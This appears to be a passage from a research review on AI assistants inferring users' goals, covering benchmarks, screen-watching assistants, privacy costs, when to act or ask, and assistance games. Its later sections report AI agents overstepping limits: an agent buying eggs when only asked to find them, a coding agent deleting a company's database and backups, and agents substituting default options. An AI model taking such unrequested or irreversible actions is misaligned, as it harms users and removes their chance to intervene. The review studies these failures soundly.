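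The second task was to predict what the person would ask for. Qwen3-Max was best at choosing the right broad category, such as programming or data analysis, with 38.2% accuracy. Looking up information accounted for 35% of requests in the dataset, so always guessing that category would do nearly as well if the test had the same mix.

Adding a memory of each person's habits, organised as a network of linked facts, raised overall accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1% on timing and from 31.2% to 39.6% on the category.

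Training on real examples helped with timing even more. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, improved from 57.3% to 74.0% after training on 741 of them. The same number of examples generated by a language model raised it only to 62.1%. One reason may be that real people ask for help in bursts with long gaps between them. When a language model played the user, its requests were spread much more evenly.

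The models in this test date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the labels would still be flawed, because they record only when students opened an AI tool. They miss students who needed help but didn't realise that AI could provide it, and they count students who opened a chatbot out of boredom as needing help.

### Predicting what someone will do next

Another approach is to predict everything a person does, not only their requests for help. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people, taken over four weeks in 2021. For each person, they trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on the first two weeks and tested it on the last. Each copy received 16 actions and had to predict the next eight, about two minutes of phone use.

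A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each prediction with what the person did and scored it from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the main actions were right but some details or their order were wrong. Only 17.1% of predictions scored at least 0.5, or 26% of those in which the predicting model was most confident. This is still impressive, since people could do almost anything next. The trained models averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3 Flash when given examples from the person's past.

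Scores varied widely between people, from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two most predictable users used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. A model can predict that this person will press "Next" again without inferring whether they are filling in surveys to save for a holiday or to pass the time.

An accurate prediction of what someone will do can be a bad guide to helping them. Shaikh and colleagues point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate. A program could correctly predict that a student will watch videos for another half hour and start the first one for her, but she may have been hoping to finish her essay.

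In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had models infer the purpose of people's actions. Their dataset contains 72,511 intentions across 52 phone apps. People supplied 13,149 of these by writing a short note about what they were doing when they switched apps in March and April 2024. Language models generated the rest, but the researchers tested only on real data.

An intention in this dataset is something like "Order a no-ice Starbucks Latte via Meituan". This is a sensible level of detail for a program that has to place the order. It leaves out the larger purpose, so the data can't show whether the person wants the coffee for herself or is buying it to make up with a colleague.

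The first task was to divide a stream of actions into separate intentions and describe each one. Without extra training, Gemini 1.5 Pro identified 69% of the divisions correctly and GPT-4o 20%. After training on the dataset, two much smaller models got all of them right. But the divisions usually fall where the person switches apps, so a model could learn to find them without learning anything about the person's intentions.

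The trained models' descriptions were less impressive. Yan and colleagues scored each description by how similar its meaning was to the person's own note. The best average was 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. They call this measure "semantic accuracy", but a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the descriptions were right.

The models also had to predict the person's next intention from up to 50 earlier ones, the time and a profile. The best model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training, chose the right category 54% of the time. Qwen-max, the best model without extra training, scored 48.5%. Yan and colleagues published these results in 2026, but most of the models they tested were already about two years old.

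### Using one person's history

When an action could serve several purposes, what the person has wanted before can help identify the right one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IntPro*, give the example of a reader who highlights a technical term. She may want a definition, a comparison with related terms or the idea's origin. If she has usually wanted comparisons, that is a good guess now. In Bayesian terms, her history replaces the prior for readers in general with one specific to her.

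IntPro first decides whether to use the person's history. If it does, it writes one or more possible explanations of the person's action and searches the history for similar explanations. This works better than searching for similar passages, because a reader can highlight two passages on the same subject for different reasons.

The tests used readers' highlights, lines spoken by scripted characters, and posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. The table shows the percentage of intentions each model identified correctly.

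| Model | Highlights (12 possible intents) | Dialogue (30) | Posts (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no history | 32.4 | 41.4 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with history | 40.2 | 46.1 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without history | 48.4 | 62.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with IntPro | 51.5 | 69.7 | 79.6 |

History clearly helped Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, outperformed Gemini mostly because it was trained on labelled examples of the same task. IntPro added another two to seven percentage points, partly through a further round of training.

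Accuracy can also hide poor results on rare reasons for highlighting. When all 12 reasons count equally, IntPro's best F1 score is only 33%. Liu and colleagues also found that the history sometimes made a prediction worse. This is hard to avoid, because when a reader who usually wants a comparison wants a definition instead, her history still suggests a comparison.

In all three tests, the models chose from a fixed list of possible intents, so the results don't show whether history would help a model think of a purpose that nobody had listed.

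### Looking for motives

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer why people behave as they do. Their program collects a day's observations and has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, group those that might share a motive. The same observation can go into several groups. For example, a morning spent on administrative tasks may suggest that someone is overcommitting herself when it is grouped with her volunteering for extra lab work, or that she is procrastinating when it is grouped with urgent work she hasn't finished. The program then groups the conclusions from different days in the same way, which helps separate lasting habits from one-off events.

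After at least four days of recording, nine people rated statements about themselves from this program and from General User Models. They rated each statement from −3 to 3 for accuracy and for depth, meaning whether it revealed something important about who they were, "not just what I do". The new program scored 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for General User Models. It scored slightly lower for accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

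These ratings measure whether people recognise themselves in a statement, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Garfinkel's students found random answers sensible when they believed the answers came from a counsellor. Mixing in statements about somebody else would show whether people reject them.

Another 12 people rated 140 actions that an AI agent could take to help with their real tasks. The program based half of the proposals on facts about the task and half on what it had inferred about the person. For a student writing a report on AI and social media, it used facts about the task to propose an outline. It had also inferred that she switched to social media when her work felt uncertain, so it proposed dividing the report into small steps with planned breaks.

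People found the two kinds of proposal equally useful in the moment, rating both 4.87 out of 7 on average. They thought the second kind met their underlying needs better (4.60 against 3.84, p = 0.01). But they were mostly rating proposals that nobody had carried out, so we don't know whether the planned breaks would have kept the student off social media.

Inferring motives also introduces new kinds of error. The program inferred that one man's cooking with friends competed with his research, and presented this as a problem. He agreed that they competed but didn't think he should cook less. Another participant found that several of the program's statements about her didn't sound like her, because it had observed her only during spring break.

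### Learning from how people react

An assistant can also learn what someone wants by offering help and recording how she responds. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep Personalization* with an assistant called Coco, which builds on General User Models. One model watches the screen and regularly writes down what the user is doing, her likely goal and whether to offer help. If so, a separate agent provides it.

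Coco treats its decision to offer help as correct if the user accepts and as a mistake if she refuses. Unlike Clippy, it remembers refusals. A program that learned only from these reactions might gradually stop offering help, since users can't reject an offer it never makes. So Coco also looks back for times when it said nothing and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. It uses the user's reactions and these missed opportunities to rewrite its own instructions.

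Shao and colleagues describe what Coco learned from one of them in a week. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" in a document as a reason to offer help. By the fifth, it offered help when he was filling in the TODO but not when he was only scrolling past it. The text on the screen could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart is progress in modelling the user's situation.

For a larger test, the researchers had a language model, Kimi-K2.6, go through recordings of computer tasks as four kinds of user and decide when each would want help. These are the F1 scores for Qwen-3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a powerful home computer, before and after it learned from each user.

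| Simulated user | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Automation first" | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| "Eager hands-on" | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| "Learning-oriented" | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| "Reserved draft" | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The average more than doubled, but nearly all of the improvement came from two of the four users. The learning-oriented user, who wanted help only when stuck, gained nothing. The false-alarm rate, or how often Coco offered unneeded help, rose from 5% to 25%. The simulation may also be too easy or too hard, since a language model reproduced the timing of real requests poorly in *ProAgentBench*.

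Ten real people then used Coco for a week, and Coco's average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of them received no suggestion they found helpful, but all six did later. For this score, the researchers counted a thumbs-up as a success, a thumbs-down or an unread dismissal as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed need.

The last rule makes the score hard to interpret, because the score can rise when people stop asking for help. If someone gets two welcome suggestions and two unwelcome ones in a day, and asks for help four times, the F1 score is 0.4. If she stops asking and nothing else changes, it rises to 0.67. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed needs that people never expressed. The study also had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn.

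### What stays off the screen

More context has fixed some of the copier's problems. An assistant that reads the screen can identify which document someone is working on, record what she has already tried, and connect an email from this morning with the form she is filling in. It can also suggest explanations that its designers never thought of.

But it has no record of what happens elsewhere. One person who tried Gumbo wished it could have captured the things she kept doing on her phone. A participant in the email study said the emails in the account were "not representative of my life". The woman who promises her neighbour a cake over the garden fence would still appear to have ordered one cake too many, because the promise would not be recorded.

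The contents of a screen can also mislead a model. General User Models attributed an interest to one person, with fairly high confidence, because of a phishing email in her inbox. She had never asked for the email and didn't want what it offered. A stronger model might have recognised the scam. A genuine advertisement that she had left open while she made lunch would be harder to interpret, because the screen would look much the same if she were considering the offer.

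Cameras and microphones would fill some of these gaps, but they wouldn't record a plan she hadn't mentioned to anyone. Zhao and colleagues expect that some context will always be "inaccessible through third-party observation", and suggest involving people in interpreting their own behaviour.

### The privacy cost of watching

Each improvement in these systems depends on collecting more data about the user. One of the five people who tried Gumbo said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." But another stopped worrying after about a day, and some forgot that it was running. Two wanted to keep it after the study and thought of more data to give it. Shaikh and colleagues connect this with the "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about privacy but give it up for something useful. If better suggestions persuade people to share more, and sharing more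 improves the suggestions, people may end up revealing far more than they would have agreed to at the start.

The system's privacy check uses what each person has shared before to infer what they would want to keep private. In the email study, it let through 7 statements, out of 180, that people considered privacy violations. Some named a participant's friends, who had agreed to write to her but not to have a program draw conclusions about them. In the screen study, the check allowed inferences about sensitive topics to be saved because the participant had discussed those topics with other people. She thought the program should be held to a stricter standard.

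Removing sensitive material has a drawback for research too. Tang and colleagues filtered out banking and medical apps and let participants delete any screenshot. They warn that this may bias their data towards less private work, so *ProAgentBench* may reveal little about how well a model would infer what someone reading her medical test results wants.

Consent is also hard to check when someone else collects the data. A smartphone manufacturer collected the real data for *Act2Intention* and reported that the participants had consented. But confidentiality rules prevented Yan and colleagues from finding out who the participants were, how the company had recruited them or how they could withdraw.

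Processing data on the user's own machine removes some of the risk. Coco's observer runs on a single graphics card, and its screenshots never leave the computer. Running locally limits it to fairly small models, while the program that inferred motives relied on larger ones running on servers. Local processing also doesn't protect a worker whose employer controls the computer, and Shao and colleagues warn that such a system could become a surveillance tool.

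Keeping screens private also makes mistakes harder to study. The researchers received only counts of the ten participants' reactions and requests, so they could see that someone had rejected a suggestion, but not what she had been doing when it appeared. To examine in detail what Coco had learned, they had to use a recording of one of themselves.

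## When should a system act, ask or do nothing?

After inferring a goal, a program still has to decide what to do about it. General User Models gave a 40% chance that Shaikh needed to buy or rent a suit for the wedding. That is enough to justify looking up a few shops, which does him almost no harm if he already owns a suit, but not enough to justify ordering one.

### The gain from right help and the cost of wrong help

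Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out a rule for decisions like this. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The designer gives each one a value, V. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, then on average:

value of acting = p × V(act, goal) + (1 − p) × V(act, no goal)

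value of not acting = p × V(don't act, goal) + (1 − p) × V(don't act, no goal)

The program should act if the first value is higher. Only two differences affect the answer. The gain is how much better off the user is with help she wants than without it, and the cost is how much worse off she is with help she doesn't want. Acting pays when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × cost, which means:

p > cost ÷ (cost + gain)

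Suppose an email program can add meetings to the user's calendar. A correct entry saves her a little typing, which we count as a gain of 1. A wrong entry is a loss of 4, because she has to notice it and delete it. The probability threshold for acting is therefore 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the program acted at a probability of 0.7, she would lose 0.5 on average.

The threshold depends on her circumstances as well as the type of help. If she is concentrating on something else and the harm from a wrong entry would be 9, the threshold rises to 0.9. If she is in a hurry and the benefit of a correct entry would be 4, it falls to 0.5. If the help is worth nothing to her, as Clippy's was to people who already knew how to write a letter, the threshold is 1, so even certainty about her goal wouldn't justify helping.

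Horvitz also considers a third option, asking the user. Suppose she always gives a true answer, but the interruption subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome. The program then helps only if she wants it to, so asking is worth p − 0.2 on average. Acting without asking is worth p − 4 × (1 − p), or 5p − 4.

| Probability that she has the goal | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −3.50 |
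| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −1.50 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The system should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, do nothing when p is lower, and act when p is higher. The old threshold of 0.8 no longer matters because it falls inside the range where asking is best. This range shrinks as questions become more annoying, and if the annoyance of a question is 0.8 or more, it is never worth asking.

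### LookOut

Horvitz applied the rule early on in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want her calendar. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or filled in an appointment for her to check and save. Users could set the two thresholds between these actions.

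Several features made wrong guesses less disruptive. If LookOut couldn't find a definite day and time in the message, it opened the calendar at a suitable week instead of guessing. If the user ignored a question, the animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut also gave people time to read before it offered help, and waited longer for longer messages.

Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut guessed right, but LookOut's task suited the rule well. The program had only one kind of goal to consider. Users also showed whether they had that goal by whether they opened the calendar, so LookOut could keep learning from them.

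### When the probability is wrong

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when a program gives a probability of 0.9, it is right about 90% of the time. Suppose the calendar program gives a probability of 0.97 in cases where it is right only 70% of the time. It will add the meeting without asking and lose 0.5 on average, whereas asking would have gained 0.5.

A program whose list of goals leaves out the real one can be badly miscalibrated in this way. The household robot that mistook packing for cooking gave cooking a probability of 98%, above the 95% threshold, so it would start helping with dinner without asking. One question could have revealed the mistake.

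### Requests in words

Someone who types a request has already shown that she wants help, so the program mainly has to work out what kind. Her words are much better evidence of this than a pause or a mouse click, but they still leave a lot out. If she types "write me a resume", for example, the program can't write a useful one without knowing what jobs she has had.

People deal with such gaps through grounding, the work they do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to conversations in which a person played the assistant. The chatbots clarified something in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%.

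The human assistants rarely clarified either, doing so in only 2% of their turns. Other differences were larger. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with people. They also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The chatbots instead provided more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns. Some of these differences may come from the tasks, which weren't the same in the two sets of conversations.

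The researchers then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening messages. For each message, the model had to choose between asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question and just answering. Models from 2024 and early 2025 were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was. Overall, they scored 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random.

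Some of these messages clearly call for a question. "I need to remove a heart" could be about a drawing, a text message or surgery. But the researchers decided when a question was necessary by using a program to predict which users would run into trouble. One message that supposedly needed clarification was "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people who ask that would rather get a list of common causes than a question. So the models probably asked too few questions, but the 2% figure makes them look worse than they were.

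### Answering too soon

Sometimes a model doesn't need to ask and only has to wait. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, which suggests an answer of three hours. Then the user mentions that two melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

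In a test of 15 models on six kinds of task, with more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. When the models got the same pieces as a list in one message, they did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, give a full answer too early, and then build on that answer even after new information showed it was wrong.

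Their best attempts were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. A user who gets a poor answer may therefore do better by starting a new conversation with everything in one message than by making corrections in the old one.

The simulated user was unusually slow to give information, but also unusually reliable, because it eventually supplied every missing fact whether or not the model asked. A real person might never mention the melting to a model that waited instead of asking.

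### Coding agents with missing instructions

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information that nobody will volunteer. In each of its 300 programming and database tasks, three to five essential details are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One task is to count "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". The agents can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about these details.

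The table shows the results for database tasks. A model passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

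The two GPT models asked too few questions. Gemini resolved more gaps but asked many irrelevant questions. No model passed more than 9% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

These pass rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps, and the chances are independent, it will resolve all four only 41% of the time. The researchers also chose gaps that no agent could fill by guessing or searching, but real instructions often have gaps that a sensible guess would fill.

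Asking everything at the start wouldn't have worked either. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Many gaps became visible only after the work had begun. Similarly, the woman at the copier revealed her misunderstanding only when she loaded page two.

Van Beek and Cohen proposed that a system advising students should ask a question only when the answer would affect its advice. *CONTRA* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. It generates programs based on different possible answers to a question, and the agent asks the question only if those programs behave differently. This method improved the choice of questions for four coding agents, but it can't help with a question that the model never generates.

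The harm done by a wrong guess also varies greatly between tasks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) cites cases in which agents from several companies took irreversible actions on live systems. If a wrong command does 999 times as much harm as the right one does good, the threshold for acting is a 0.999 probability that the command is right. An incomplete instruction will rarely justify that much confidence.

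### What has changed with newer models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the tasks that Laban and Hayashi used and gave them to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. On average, the models got 91.7% right when they received the whole task in one message and 55.4% when they received it in pieces. The average includes some small, older models, but the newer ones also had trouble.

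Code was the exception. GPT-5.6 Luna almost closed the gap there, scoring 96% with a single message and 93% with several, but on database queries it fell from 94% to 43%. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on these queries. That is odd for models of such different ability, and something about the test may be limiting their scores.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own answers to complete instructions largely closes the gap caused by missing information. This suggests that the models can already do the tasks but need to learn when to use that ability.

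The newest models can also ask useful questions when instructed to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra completed 67%, the most of the nine models that went through the questioning stage.

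This is strong evidence that questions can be valuable, but the conditions were ideal. The client was a language model with the complete requirements, and another model checked its replies before the agents received them. Answering questions therefore took up no person's time, and the agents nearly always got good answers. The agents were also instructed to clarify important details, so the test doesn't show whether they would have asked without being told to.

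The agents also misunderstood some of the answers they got. When Li and colleagues tested them on requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents got between 3% and 6% wrong, depending on the model.

### The case against asking

Each question interrupts someone, which is easy to miss when a simulated client answers every question. With the earlier numbers, five questions with a penalty of 0.2 each would cancel the gain from adding the meeting. Trinh and colleagues point out that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

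The person may also not know the answer. Suppose the user of the calendar program can answer only half the time, whether or not she wants help. When she can't, the program uses the rule for acting or doing nothing. Asking is then best only when the probability that she wants help is between 0.4 and 0.9, instead of between 0.2 and 0.95. Similarly, someone planning a party may not know what kind of cake she wants until she has seen a few. Showing her three cakes would probably help more than asking her to describe one.

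A question can also mislead if it rests on a wrong assumption. If the Xerox copier had asked the woman loading page two, "Do you want to copy another document?", she could truthfully have answered no, because page two was part of the same document. A program that assumed she had a one-page original would then have concluded that she had finished.

In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) recorded several of these problems in everyday use. In October 2024, 12 graduate students spent two weeks with PITCH, a chatbot based on GPT-4. It messaged them each morning to ask about their plans and each evening to ask how the day had gone. On some days, it also promoted a particular goal, such as setting aside time for undisturbed work.

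One morning, PITCH asked a student to find an hour or two for focused work. The student replied that they had a migraine. PITCH expressed sympathy and suggested blocking out time for later, then asked for one to two hours "immediately after you feel better", and then proposed a session after class. The student finally said, "No thanks." PITCH was flexible about the time but still treated the work as something the student should schedule.

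PITCH also asked several questions at once and replied to every message immediately. One evening, it asked a student how the day had gone and whether he had tackled his planned tasks. He wrote "Perfect", then "Yes, I started all of them", then "Hopefully I will finish by this weekend". Together these answered both questions sensibly, but PITCH responded to each message with a new question, so his second and third messages looked like answers to something else. This was another dialogue of the deaf, even though PITCH could read everything he wrote.

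Students left 109 of the 336 conversations without answering PITCH's last message. Some may have been busy, and others may have learned that every reply would bring another question. One student said "Bye" twice, and PITCH said goodbye each time.

When PITCH had a particular goal for the day, the students refused more suggestions (3.7% of their turns, compared with 1.2%) but also accepted more (10.5%, compared with 6.6%), so they didn't simply dislike being asked. They gave some explanation of their situation in 39% of their refusals. A better program could have used the migraine to change its plans for the conversation, and a newer model might well do so, although the fixed goals in PITCH's instructions would still make that less likely.

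Even a clarification that doesn't change the task can lead to mistakes if the program handles it badly. When Chen and colleagues added two such messages from the user, average accuracy fell by another 4.4 percentage points. When the user suggested a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than when the change was never discussed. For example, someone buying four bags might consider buying two and then decide to stay with four, and the model might still calculate the price of two. In these tests the user raised the rejected idea, but an assistant that asks "Did you mean two?" also puts a wrong number into the conversation.

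### Looking instead of asking

A program can sometimes get the missing information without asking the user. Someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. The program could ask if that is the reason, or it could check her calendar and reply that she is in the café but busy.

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in a small simulated town that limits how many facts it can look up before answering a question. It sets the limit by estimating, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the literal question and what the user may want to know. If the gap is below 0.2, it looks up nothing. The assistant can see the characters' locations and activities from the start, but it has to look up their moods, plans and availability.

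The researchers wrote 100 questions with hidden needs and had a language model score how well the answers met them. AURA scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for an assistant that could look things up but didn't estimate the gap, and 0.22 for one that answered from the visible facts alone. The improvement was largest for questions about whether someone was available, but AURA did worse than the assistant without the estimate on questions that hid a larger goal.

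The estimated gap was useful for deciding whether to look anything up, but it was a poor predictor of how much looking things up would help. Questions with larger gaps benefited less (correlation −0.33), partly because the simpler assistant already handled many of them well. AURA also chose which facts to look up, but it did slightly better when the researchers made it follow a fixed order instead.

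AURA met more unstated needs than the simpler assistant, but eight people who compared their answers rated AURA's significantly lower for factual accuracy. Its answers were nearly twice as long, and the researchers found that AURA often added claims its lookups didn't support. The tests also used small language models, and the researchers invented the users' needs, so the results don't show how often a real person who asks where Lin Wei is wants to know anything else.

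Looking things up can also move the burden from the user to someone else. The user avoids a question, but Lin Wei may not want an assistant to tell people what mood she is in.

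## How should a system be designed to act on goals it has only inferred?

When Bluebonnet guessed wrong, its users lost some time and paper. The program could display the wrong instruction, but a person still had to carry it out and could think first. An AI agent that controls a browser, a mailbox or a company's servers carries out the step itself. By the time the user discovers a misunderstanding, the agent may already have spent her money or deleted her files.

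In 2025, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought him a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card. Someone who asks for cheap eggs probably wants to buy some, so the agent may have inferred his larger goal correctly. But he had asked only for information, and he probably didn't want to pay $31.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include this case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 incidents. They searched two public databases of AI failures for cases involving agents and checked each one against its news reports. Two of the researchers then sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, with some incidents belonging to several. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, so they also recorded how much the system did on its own. In 453 "low autonomy" incidents,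 the user took part in each step. In the other 242, the system took the lead and the user mostly delegated, approved or observed.

The table shows the seven types that bear most directly on acting for someone.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 | 38 |
| The user couldn't easily pause or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
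| The user had no time to step in | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could properly repair the damage | 22 | 20 |
| The user couldn't tell what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |

Agents went beyond the request in 38% of incidents at both levels of autonomy. But users had no time to step in during 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1% of the low-autonomy ones. In one such high-autonomy incident, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover publicly reported failures, so they don't measure how often each type happens in ordinary use. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are more recent, so some of the difference may come from changes in the products or in what journalists report.

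An agent can also get a goal wrong after the user has stated it. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a GPT-5 agent that operates ordinary Windows programs. Over three weeks, the participants gave it 1,258 commands, and it fully completed 52.5% of them. In 68 of the other 597, it replaced what the user had asked for with a common option. When someone asked for custom margins in Word, for example, it sometimes chose the "Normal" or "Narrow" setting. In 89 of the 431 commands that it partly completed, it missed one of the user's requirements, for example by changing the font to Arial but not the size to 14.

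In choosing normal margins, the agent seems to have relied on the prior that most people want them and ignored that nobody who did would ask for custom ones. But it may instead have picked the nearest option it could reach, because the custom settings were in a dialog box it often failed to open. Newer models probably make this mistake less often. It is particularly bad for blind users, who have to check the margins with a screen reader, while a sighted person might notice the error at a glance.

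### Keeping the goal uncertain

Designers can try to prevent such errors by having the system choose its actions without ever treating one guess about the goal as settled. Fern and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in 2014, in which the goal is a hidden part of the situation and the assistant has to act without observing it. The person is simply part of the assistant's environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player instead. Their assistance game works like this:

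1. The person knows her objective. The machine knows only how probable each possible objective is.
2. On each turn, both players observe the state of the world, choose an action, and then observe what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's objective.

The machine therefore does well only if the person does, but it doesn't acquire her tastes. If she wants coffee in the morning, the machine is rewarded when she has coffee, not when it has coffee itself.

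The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the machine what she wants. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each staple is worth 0.51 to the person and each paperclip 0.49. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
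|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

If she were working alone, she would make two staples. But the robot would infer from this that she likes staples much more than paperclips, because most people who make two staples do. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. An observer who assumed she was working alone would wrongly conclude that she had no preference. In effect, the game turns keyhole recognition into intended recognition, because she chooses her action partly to shape what the robot infers.

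A person can signal a goal even by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game in which a person and a robot cook together and only the person knows the recipe. In one case with two possible recipes, the person's best move is to wait, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

The users and the copier also waited for each other, but their waiting communicated nothing. Waiting works as a signal in the cooking game because the solution gives both players matching strategies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot be programmed to follow such a strategy, and they leave open how real people and machines would arrive at matching ones.

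### An assistant that builds houses

The Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* had to work with real people without having agreed on a strategy with them. It avoids listing the 10^400 possible houses by making a separate prediction for each of the 1,100 places in the building area. For each place, a neural network estimates the probability of ten kinds of block, including air. The network also predicts the person's next action, and the assistant uses both predictions to try out sequences of moves before it chooses one.

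A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant estimates a 70% chance that a block is correct, placing it gains 0.4 points on average. If the estimate is below 50%, the assistant does better to leave the space alone. Some jobs need very little information about the goal. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without inferring anything about the roof.

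The points are for the whole house, whoever places the blocks. The researchers also tried rewarding a simpler assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because it might benefit from stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with. Simulated builders that nearly always chose the best action had finished about 80% of a house after three minutes, while real people had finished 25%. These simulated builders also predicted people's actions poorly, and assistants that practised with them helped the least. The most useful simulated builder both planned and imitated recordings from five people. This supports the earlier suggestion that better models of people are worth the effort.

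Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in varying orders: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced Minecraft player. They needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the experienced player.

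The assistant's handling of corrections particularly impressed people. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It used the person's action as evidence about the house they wanted, whereas Bluebonnet registered only that the document handler had been lowered.

Minecraft is a forgiving place to test this, however, because removing a wrong block takes one action, whereas returning a wrong purchase may take an afternoon. The participants could also see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they never had to decide what they wanted and had no reason to change their minds.

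*AssistanceZero* suggests training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which knew the task, would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. This would give the chatbot a reason to ask questions, whereas training it to give single answers that people rate highly discourages it from asking. The paper only outlines this idea, whose success would depend on how realistic the simulated users were.

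Bluebonnet treated the goal on its form as fixed. A system designed as an assistance game would have allowed for other goals, so it could have interpreted the two women's raising and lowering of the handler as a sign that they wanted to skip ahead and copy from the master they had already made.

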